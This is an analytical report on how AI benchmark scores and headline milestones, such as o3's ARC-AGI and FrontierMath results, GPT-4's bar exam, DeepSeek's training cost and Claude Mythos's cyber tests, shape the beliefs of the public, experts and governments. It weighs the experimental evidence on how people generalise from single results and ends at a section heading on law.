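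If a higher score reliably means less time, the trial would show how much less. Pairs of models with equal scores, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at Epoch AI, would show how large a mistake a buyer could make by looking only at the score.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of the central part of this design. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had an AI model, nobody had reason to decline to take part over having to work without one, but the study therefore can't compare AI with no AI. It also used a single task with an easily measured result, the kind at which AI does best, so the speed-up may be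 smaller in other work.

The full study would have to be large. The width of the confidence interval in METR's 2025 trial suggests that the logarithm of task time has a standard deviation σ of about 0.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* in average log time between two models, researchers need roughly 16σ²/*d*² tasks per model. Detecting a difference of about 10% (*d* = 0.1) would take about 576 tasks per model. METR's trial had 246 tasks in total, enough to detect only much larger effects.

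Even this would measure tasks, not whole jobs. Chen and Stratton found that faster coding can simply create a queue for reviewers, so researchers would also have to assign models to entire teams and track their finished output for several months. By then the models would be out of date, but the relationship between scores and work might still hold for their successors. Researchers could check this by using each new model's benchmark scores to predict team output, and publishing the prediction before anyone started work with the model.

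## How people generalise from one striking result

Few people who choose an AI model, or form an opinion about AI, have a trial like that to go by. Most hear that a model has done one impressive or foolish thing and guess what else it can do. In experiments, these guesses are fairly predictable, because people judge a machine's abilities by what humans find hard and tend not to allow for results they haven't seen. It is much less clear how far news of real milestones changes opinion outside the laboratory.

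### Judging a machine by human difficulty

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) gives the most detailed account of human projection. In its model, people think of ability as a single scale and believe that it matters most on hard tasks. They therefore take success on a hard task as strong evidence of ability, because a weak candidate would probably have failed. They take failure on an easy task as strong evidence against ability, because almost any able candidate would have succeeded.

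This works well for judging people. Suppose an able person solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak person solves 90% and 10%. Now suppose a machine's success has nothing to do with what people find hard, so that a strong machine solves 80% of problems of either kind and a weak one 40%. An observer who starts with even odds and sees one result should reach these conclusions:

| Result seen | Chance that a person is able | Chance that the machine is strong |
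|---|---|---|
| Success on a hard problem | 86% | 67% |
| Success on an easy problem | 52% | 67% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 31% | 25% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 9% | 25% |

Someone who judges the machine as if it were a person will be too impressed by a hard success and too discouraged by an easy failure. Dreyfuss and Raux also allow for partial projection. If δᴴ is a task's difficulty for people and δᴬ its difficulty for AI, the difficulty that an observer expects it to have for AI is

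λδᴴ + (1 − λ)δᴬ

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection).

To test the model, the study used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It got about one problem in five wrong, whether people found the problems easy or hard.

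Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT had solved particular problems and another 222 to predict whether a randomly chosen person had. Both groups earned more for accurate predictions. The first group expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Their average prediction of 80% was very close to its real score, but they were poor at predicting which problems it would fail.

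Predictions of ChatGPT's performance fell by 3.2 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, while predictions of a person's performance fell by 6.5 points. This could mean that participants only partly expected ChatGPT to find the same problems hard as people do, or that they thought of it as an unusually able person. The second explanation fits the finding that, among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, predictions of a person's performance fell at nearly the same rate as predictions of ChatGPT's.

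In the part of the experiment closest to reading about a milestone, participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and then revised their prediction of whether it would solve another. The estimates imply that success on a hard problem raised the prediction by about 13 points more than success on an easy one. Failure on an easy problem lowered it by only about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. The problem they had to predict was itself hard, so part of the 13-point difference may have arisen because participants thought another hard problem was more relevant to it.

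A model released today would probably solve nearly all of these school problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about where current AI fails and better evidence about people. Projection misleads people less when a model's difficulties closely match human ones, and that match can change with each new model. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. Someone who knows almost nothing about a system needs a starting assumption, and learning its abilities one task at a time would be slow.

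### Giving a machine too much work, or too little

In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign mathematics problems either to a person or to an AI system. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the harder problems. Participants practised on 60 problems, seeing each time whether their choice had succeeded, and then decided who should handle ten more of each kind.

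Some participants worked with "Morgan", an AI that had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. Others worked with the same AI under the name "black box", with no human features. Of the 59 people who had Morgan, 34% gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the 58 who had the black box. The black box version also made people think less of the AI before they began, which could have made them more cautious, but the difference remained when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for these starting beliefs.

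A person who trusted Morgan with everything would solve 13.2 of the final 20 problems on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy and 10.1 for someone who refused to use the AI at all. With these success rates, a person who gave up on the AI after one silly error would lose far more than one who trusted it too widely.

Projection can produce that kind of rejection too. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a trial with Dewey, a chatbot on an American parenting website that matches each question to a human-vetted answer. When the match is wrong, the user gets good advice about something else. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents three helpful conversations and then two unhelpful ones. Some participants saw understandable mistakes, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others saw odd ones, such as advice on baby food brands in response to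 the same question. Other parents had rated the two kinds of mistake as equally useless.

Odd mistakes reduced trust in the chatbot, Dewey, by 75% more than understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen odd mistakes chose to receive a link to Dewey instead of a list of articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it, so the evidence on actual use is weak, while the effect on trust is much clearer.

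A later experiment found less evidence of projection. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

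More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones. That difference could be chance, but the data are also compatible with an effect of about three cents, roughly the effect of two extra errors. Errors on simple diagrams did make people somewhat less optimistic about AI in general, as measured by a questionnaire.

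These results conflict less than they seem to. Anthis and colleagues varied only which tasks the tool failed, and Dreyfuss and Raux also found a weaker effect for failures than for successes. Participants in the diagram experiment also saw all ten attempts and a summary of the errors, while someone who reads about a milestone usually sees one success. Projection may matter less when people see a full record, though neither experiment tested this.

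### How a better model can be less useful

The model that scores highest may not serve people best if they decide where to use it by generalising from a few answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good at every task, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may assume it can do all mathematics.

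Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind. She gives the first model only the arithmetic, and it gets all 100 right. She gives the second model all the questions, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The second model has given her 100 more correct answers, but also 100 wrong ones that she believes, so she is worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise, covering 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. For example, they might expect a model that can answer college physics questions to manage elementary mathematics, but draw no conclusion about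 whether it can answer questions on Japanese literature.

The researchers trained a statistical model on these examples to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. A widely shared blunder could therefore affect opinion at least as easily as a widely shared success.

They then used the statistical model to estimate how confident people would be in eight language models' answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first, with a score of 0.569. When they weighted errors for a user who needs to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca 7B came first, with 0.392.

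This is weaker evidence against GPT-4 than the ranking suggests. At the strictest setting, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in a model's wrong answers, and making fewer mistakes barely improves it. For those wrong answers, people would have put the chance of a correct answer at a little over 60% in both cases, with GPT-4 only one or two points higher. The comparison also used just 500 sampled pairs of questions, and it relied on predicted beliefs instead of people's own. Vafa and colleagues prove that a better model can do worse once people choose where to use it, but they don't show that GPT-4 did more harm than weaker models.

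The same difficulty applies to newer systems. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if nobody can tell where it will fail.

### Expecting one general intelligence

People also seem to expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or a language model. The researchers had chosen models that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners.

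Participants who never learned their partner's real scores expected an AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 and a person to beat them by 0.8. Those who saw the real scores after every set still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 questions above an equally good person by the sixteenth set.

People also expected an AI's scores on different topics to be much more closely related than a person's. When a weak AI did badly in the first round, people lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though their estimates for mathematics and video games were already too low. They learned that the AI was better at some topics than others but underestimated the differences.

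The expectation was mistaken in that experiment because the researchers had matched the AI models to people. It may be more reasonable for current models, whose scores on many benchmarks tend to rise together, but any one model can still have large gaps in what it can do. Users need to know about those gaps but may not look for them. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which people tended to decide that a language model either could or could not do something.

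### Forgetting the results that nobody showed them

The economist Benjamin Enke studied how people deal with evidence they don't see. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), he had a computer draw six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and paid participants for estimating the average accurately.

Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the other numbers that agreed with the guess. If there were fewer than three, it added some that disagreed to bring the total to three. It held back the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. So anyone who had guessed "above" could work out that every missing number was 50, 70 or 90, and so 70 on average.

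In one round, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. But two numbers were missing, and counting each as 70 gives (520 + 140)/6 = 110. The participants' average estimate was about 119. In a comparison group, where the computer displayed a 70 in place of each missing number, the average estimate was about 110, so people could do the arithmetic when they could see all the information.

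Although the average was 119, about 60% of participants usually either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. Practice on six earlier tasks, with feedback on each round, did not help. An on-screen reminder about the missing numbers cut the error by about half, which suggests that many people had never thought of them. People also neglected the missing numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average, even though the missing ones were no harder to work out.

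In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found strong evidence that participants in an investment game, who could learn from others' outcomes, failed to account for how the outcomes they saw had been selected. The problem was worse when the other players were more sophisticated.

Readers of AI news face a harder problem than Enke's participants did, because nobody tells them which results are missing or how the rest were chosen. If a developer runs ten tests and announces one win, a reader who doesn't consider the other nine may give the news more than three times its proper weight. Readers seem likely to make this mistake, but Enke's experiment used numbers on a screen, not AI results.

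Projection and neglect of missing results could reinforce each other. Companies tend to announce successes on tasks that people find hard, and both effects should then make readers too optimistic. Critics tend to share failures on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the letters in a word, which should make readers too pessimistic. People's beliefs could therefore depend heavily on whose posts and articles they read. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments saw both kinds of news together.

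### Does news of AI progress change public opinion?

Public opinion seems harder to move than the predictions of laboratory participants, who revise them within minutes. In March 2024 Anil Menon, a political scientist at the University of California, Merced, and BaoBao Zhang ran a survey experiment with 2,440 American adults. According to UC Merced (2025), three randomly chosen groups each read a forecast that AI capable of replacing many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast.

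People who read that the change was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* quotes the researchers' conclusion that beliefs about the risks of automation "are stubborn". Participants given the early dates did not dramatically revise their expectations or demand new policies.

The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. With about 610 people in each group, the shares giving a particular answer could differ by five or six percentage points by chance. Some participants may also not have believed a forecast that AI was only two years away. More importantly, they read about a date, not about something AI had done. People can dismiss a prediction and still be impressed when a machine passes the bar exam.

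Some Americans may also have thought advanced AI was close before anyone told them it was. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a pilot survey from the late 2010s in which the public's median estimate was a 44% chance of such AI by 2027 and a 62% chance by 2037. Experts at the time expected it later. If people already expect something soon, an early date gives them little reason to change their minds.

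Heavy news coverage does not automatically make AI a public priority. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, notes that AI was not among Americans' 20 most important issues after a year of constant headlines, though in January it was rising in importance faster than any other issue. According to the AI Futures Project, forecasters overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI in 2025.

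Milestones could still affect the public despite this evidence. A person may come to believe that AI is far more capable and still care more about the price of food. Other survey experiments have changed people's support for AI by showing them mock news articles about its benefits or dangers. But support, worry and political importance are all different from beliefs about what AI can do, and an unrepresentative milestone would distort those beliefs first.

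### Experts changed their forecasts quickly

AI researchers' expectations have moved much more. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that a year later the date had moved to 2047, which cut the expected wait from 38 years to 24. Forecasts for many narrower achievements also moved earlier.

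The forecasts had previously been fairly steady. In a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machine learning researchers also put the 50% date at 2060, though their definition of human-level AI differed slightly. Some had taken part in an earlier survey, and their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

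OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. These releases, and the results that companies announced with them, may have changed researchers' minds, but the surveys can't separate the effect of a famous exam result from that of using the models every day or reading technical papers. The groups surveyed also differed, with 738 researchers taking part in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Question wording is less of a concern, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of the year before.

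Even if milestones caused the shift, the researchers may have been right to change their minds. Forecasters in the early 2020s had repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores, so bringing the dates forward could have corrected an earlier mistake. The forecast is for 2047, so it is too early to tell whether they moved the dates too far or not far enough.

The exact dates are not very reliable because they depend heavily on how the question is framed. The 2023 survey also asked when it would be possible to fully automate all occupations. The combined forecast was 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for all tasks, even though the two questions describe very similar outcomes. The occupation forecast had also moved earlier, from 2164 the year before, so the direction of change is more convincing than either date.

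Forecasts also depend on which experts are surveyed. The people who forecast AI progress for 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That is 17 years earlier than the 2023 survey's date, but it doesn't show that experts in general now expect such AI 17 years sooner. These forecasters chose to take part in a survey that, according to Epoch AI, helps track a particular view in which AI soon speeds up its own development. Their definition was also easier to meet than the 2023 survey's because it left out physical work and cost.

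Expert opinion can also produce misleading headlines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents results from a panel of AI experts, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would develop new cures for cancer and outperform any human software engineer. A reader objected that the experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of events. If the objection is right, the 23% is not the probability of the rapid scenario, because an expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

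The researchers lived through a year of new models between surveys, while Menon and Zhang's participants read one short text, so comparing the two groups can't show that only experts respond to evidence. A fair comparison would require asking both groups the same questions before and after the same events.

### Experiments with real milestones

Very few researchers have tested what happens when people read about a real capability milestone. Dreyfuss and Raux showed people single answers to school problems, and Menon and Zhang gave them forecast dates. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how strong benchmark results may lead practitioners to expect similar gains on untested tasks, but only as an example in a theoretical model. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy,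 on what people know about AI and automation and what economic effects they expect. This is closer to public opinion than a mathematics quiz is, but knowledge of automation differs from a reaction to a milestone.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a real announcement of a success, the same announcement with the number of failed attempts added, a report of a striking failure, or nothing about AI. Everyone would then predict how often the model would succeed at 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a lease or planning a week of meals. If individual predictions have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 400 people in each group, or 1,600 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups.

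The researchers should also run the model on the same 20 tasks. Suppose people who didn't read about the success expect the model to succeed 50% of the time, people who did expect 70%, and it actually succeeds 75% of the time. The announcement would have made readers more optimistic and more accurate. If the model succeeded only 55% of the time, the same 20-point rise would have made them less accurate. Asking again a month later would show whether the effect lasts, which matters more for public opinion than what people believe just after reading.

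## How milestones reach government reports and decisions

Officials can ask experts what a striking AI result means, and sometimes order their own tests. But they may have to publish a report or make a decision before anyone outside the developer has examined the model properly. OpenAI's o3 is a useful case because testers ran the same two benchmarks before and after its release.

### The scores OpenAI announced in December 2024

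On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that the public could not yet use, with record scores on two hard benchmarks. One was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that involve working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applying it to a new one. People find most of the puzzles easy, but ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that OpenAI's GPT language models had improved only from 0% to 5% in four years. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing.

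ARC Prize ran this test on 100 non-public tasks. In the cheaper run, o3 produced six samples per task, at an estimated $26 per task. In the more expensive run, it produced 1,024 samples per task, at an estimated $4,560 per task. Hiring a person to solve a task would cost about $5. OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. This is a normal use of training tasks, but nobody had tested a version without that training to see how much it helped. ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough but said o3 was not AGI, since it still failed some very easy tasks.

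On the other benchmark, FrontierMath, OpenAI ran its own test and announced a score of more than 25%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) puts most rival models at about 2%.

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was secret until the o3 announcement, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave the details. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so in December nobody could yet use such a set to check o3's score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch AI was free to tell them and admitted that it should have been more open.

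### The note in the International AI Safety Report

The first International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit of governments in Paris. Ninety-six experts produced it, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. These governments did not endorse its content. The UK government's web page for the document, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), describes it as independent and free of policy recommendations.

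The experts had finished writing the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) on 5 December, two weeks before OpenAI announced o3, so the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added a note ahead of the key findings. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that AI progress might stay fast or even speed up, and that giving a model more computing power for each problem might overcome earlier limits. He also cautioned that there was no public information about how o3 performed in the real world, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks.

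Bengio's note includes a chart of scores on FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and two other benchmarks. The caption mentions that some recent models benefited from better software around them and more computing power. The note does not mention how much more computing power o3 used, or that OpenAI trained it on ARC-AGI tasks and funded FrontierMath.

A news story about the report dropped some of the qualifications on the o3 result. Jackson (2025), in *UK’s International AI Safety Report Shows Progress is at Breakneck Speed*, opened with the o3 breakthrough, although the report runs to more than 200 pages and covers topics from fake images to energy use. She kept the warning about real-world tasks, but wrote that the report had assessed o3, when Bengio had only relayed other people's tests. She also wrote that the results "confirm" the value of more computing, while Bengio had written that they suggest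 it may help.

### The tests of the released model

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and both benchmarks gave much lower scores:

| Benchmark | Model and setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December preview, 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December preview, 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Released o3, medium reasoning | 53% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Released o3, low reasoning | 41% |
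| FrontierMath | December preview, OpenAI's test | over 25% |
| FrontierMath | Released o3, Epoch AI's test | about 10% |

These gaps can arise without cheating. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the preview. OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other products and enabled it to interpret images, but had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI. The released model also used less computing power.

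Less computing probably doesn't explain the whole drop on ARC-AGI-1. Using 172 times as much computing raised the preview's score by only 12 points, while the released model at medium reasoning scored 23 points below the preview's lower-compute run. This comparison is rough because extra computing may help more at lower scores, but it suggests that the change of model or the missing practice also mattered.

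At its highest reasoning setting, the released o3 got 82% of its answers right, a figure someone could have used to defend the December score. But it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks. ARC Prize noticed that the first answers to come back tended to be for easier tasks and kept the result off its leaderboard. The model had solved about 30 tasks for certain, so its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%.

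On FrontierMath, too, more than one thing had changed. BusinessGhana quotes Epoch AI as suggesting that OpenAI had used more powerful software around the model, more computing or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). The different problem set probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If o3 had solved 25% of the 180 problems, or 45, and the larger set included those 45, it would have scored at least 15.5% on that set even if it had failed every other problem. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, but the higher one became the headline result.

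Neither FrontierMath score is very precise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, and these errors may have lowered both scores.

Released models passed both December 2024 scores within a year. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $12 per task, and OpenAI reported a score of about 40% for GPT-5.2 on the main part of FrontierMath. The previewed model was expensive and customers could not yet buy it, but its scores were a good sign of where AI was heading.

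### How well the note held up

Bengio's main conclusion did not depend on the higher scores. Even the released o3's 53% on ARC-AGI-1 was far above GPT-4o's 5%, so he could have written nearly the same note in April. He was also right about the value of using more computing power while a model works on a problem. The 2026 edition of the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to this technique.

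But two more sentences would have made the note more useful to officials, one on the cost of the highest score and one on OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. An official worried about misuse needs to know whether a capability costs $26 or $4,560 per task, because that affects how many people could use it. The warning about real-world performance was useful, but a reader could accept it and still assume that the scores described the model OpenAI was about to sell.

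The note is hard to connect to any government decision, because the report recommends no policies and officials who read it were also reading the news about o3. The note shows that a company's result can enter an official document within six weeks, before anyone has tested the product, but it is much weaker evidence that such results change what governments do.

### A chief justice and the bar exam

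A milestone changes a decision if officials would otherwise have acted differently or later. If they had already chosen a course, it only helps them explain it. Chief Justice John Roberts used GPT-4's bar exam result in the second way when he discussed AI in the Supreme Court's *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*. He wrote that law professors reported "with both awe and angst" that AI could apparently earn Bs on law school assignments and even pass the bar exam.

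Roberts did not repeat the claim about the top 10%, so the later dispute over GPT-4's percentile hardly affects his report. He also gave evidence of AI's failures, describing lawyers who had submitted briefs citing cases that an AI tool had made up. Without relying on an exam score, he concluded that any use of AI "requires caution and humility" and that judges would not become obsolete, because they have to weigh things like a defendant's shaking hand or quivering voice.

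The only official step Roberts mentioned was that several federal court committees would consider how to use AI in litigation. Amy Howe, who covers the Supreme Court as a journalist, wrote in her account of the report that ChatGPT had made news in the legal world that year. The exam result may have helped Roberts choose his subject. But the invented cases gave courts a more immediate reason to act, because judges had already received briefs citing them.

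### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

People often say that an AI milestone prompted China's national AI plan. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Ke Jie, the world's best player of the board game Go. The investor Kai-Fu Lee notes in *AI Superpowers* that the Chinese government issued its plan less than two months later, which aimed to make China the world centre of AI innovation by 2030.

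Some direct evidence links the Go defeats to the plan. Quartz cites a New York Times report in which two professors who had advised China on AI said the defeats had played a role in the plan's ambitions. The professors were in a position to know, but they were unnamed, and "played a role" could mean anything from prompting the plan to slightly changing it.

Ke Jie's loss to AlphaGo is unlikely to have started work on the Chinese State Council's *Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), because the translation says the plan was completed on 8 July, about six weeks after his last game. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Policy and China*, experts from across the bureaucracy drafted the plan. They would have struggled to do so from scratch in six weeks. AlphaGo's defeat of the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 left far more time to influence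 them.

Specialists also found ordinary political reasons for the plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, Creemers calls it "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning". A Council on Foreign Relations analysis describes it partly as an attempt by the science ministry to regain control of high technology policy. Chinese companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018).

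These explanations are compatible with the professors' account, because a ministry that wants more authority can use a famous defeat to win support for a plan it already favours. AlphaGo therefore most likely made the plan more ambitious or more urgent, but only drafts from before the matches could show by how much.

### DeepSeek's training cost

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. News reports said that DeepSeek had trained it for less than $6 million. The figure came from the company's technical report on V3, the model it had built R1 on. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It stated that this covered only the official training of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments.

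Many people nevertheless took it as the full cost of catching up with American companies. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call for American industry.

People on both sides of the existing argument over American limits on chip exports to China could cite the number. Opponents argued that the limits had failed, since DeepSeek had managed with fewer and weaker chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in an essay that month that the limits had become more important. The United States began restricting these exports in October 2022 and announced further rules two weeks before the fall in Nvidia's shares. When it restricted another Nvidia chip in April 2025, DeepSeek's success may have added to the pressure, but the policy was already more than two years old.

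The cost of training a model is also different from the cost of using it. Bengio mentioned R1 in his note as a sign that researchers were making reasoning models cheaper to run. Jackson cites an estimate from the journal Nature that an experiment costing more than $370 with o1 would cost less than $10 with R1. For a government that wants to know who can afford to use such a model, that comparison matters more than the training cost, and it does not depend on what DeepSeek left out of its training figure.

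### Claude Mythos and the American government

The clearest case of a milestone changing what officials did came in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, explains that the company had found in its own tests that the model could discover hidden software flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool.

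That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting about the danger. Many of the executives were already in Washington, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting, and Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying it was meant to make the bankers aware of the cyber risks. The two officials would hardly have called a meeting on this subject without Mythos.

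Later in April, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

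The test supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a large advance, but not the belief that it could break into any bank. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. Mythos also failed a second simulation. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but that it was uncertain how the model would do against well-defended ones.

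That second result was out of date within weeks. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six on the first simulation could be chance, but completing the second at all was new.

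AISLE, a competing security company, also challenged the announcement. Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE gave small, freely available models the pieces of code in which Mythos had found its most publicised flaws. The small models recovered much of the same analysis, and all eight that AISLE tested spotted one of the flaws. The Decoder reported this under the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, which went well beyond the evidence. Fort himself says the experiment does not show that small models could find and exploit such flaws on their own, because AISLE had already picked out the relevant code.

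In a follow-up test, AISLE gave six small models a corrected version of the code, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs. Suppose a program has 10,000 safe sections and 10 faulty ones. A model that flagged every faulty section and two thirds of the safe ones would produce about 6,700 false alarms for 10 real flaws. Ordinary safe code may cause fewer false alarms than newly repaired code, but a model that finds a flaw when shown where to look may still be of little use for searching a whole program.

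Mythos's effect on American policy on AI testing is harder to judge. On its first day, the Trump administration revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing, but on 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up government tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the reversal to Mythos. Yet one of two sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that a related plan for Pentagon safety tests was already being developed before Mythos. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that a federal body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already tested unreleased models by agreement with their developers, under a process that began during Biden's presidency. Mythos probably hastened the order and weakened opposition to it, while officials took many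 of the order's ideas from earlier policy.

The government's strongest action concerned two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that in mid-June the government told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, and that the company complied by shutting them off for every customer. Officials said they feared that hostile users could get round the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026), and they lifted the restrictions within weeks. Their stated concern was the safeguards, but they would have had little reason to worry about these if they had thought the models incapable.

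Whether officials should act before outsiders have tested a company's claim depends on what the action costs. Suppose a meeting and the security checks it prompts cost $10 million, and a successful attack on a bank would cost $10 billion. The meeting is worth holding if it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the attack, so an unconfirmed claim can justify it. Cutting off every customer costs far more and needs better evidence, including evidence that attackers have no good substitute. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that other AI security tools already rivalled Mythos at finding serious flaws. If that is right, attackers may have had alternatives, and the restrictions would have prevented less harm.

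### Scores and thresholds in the law

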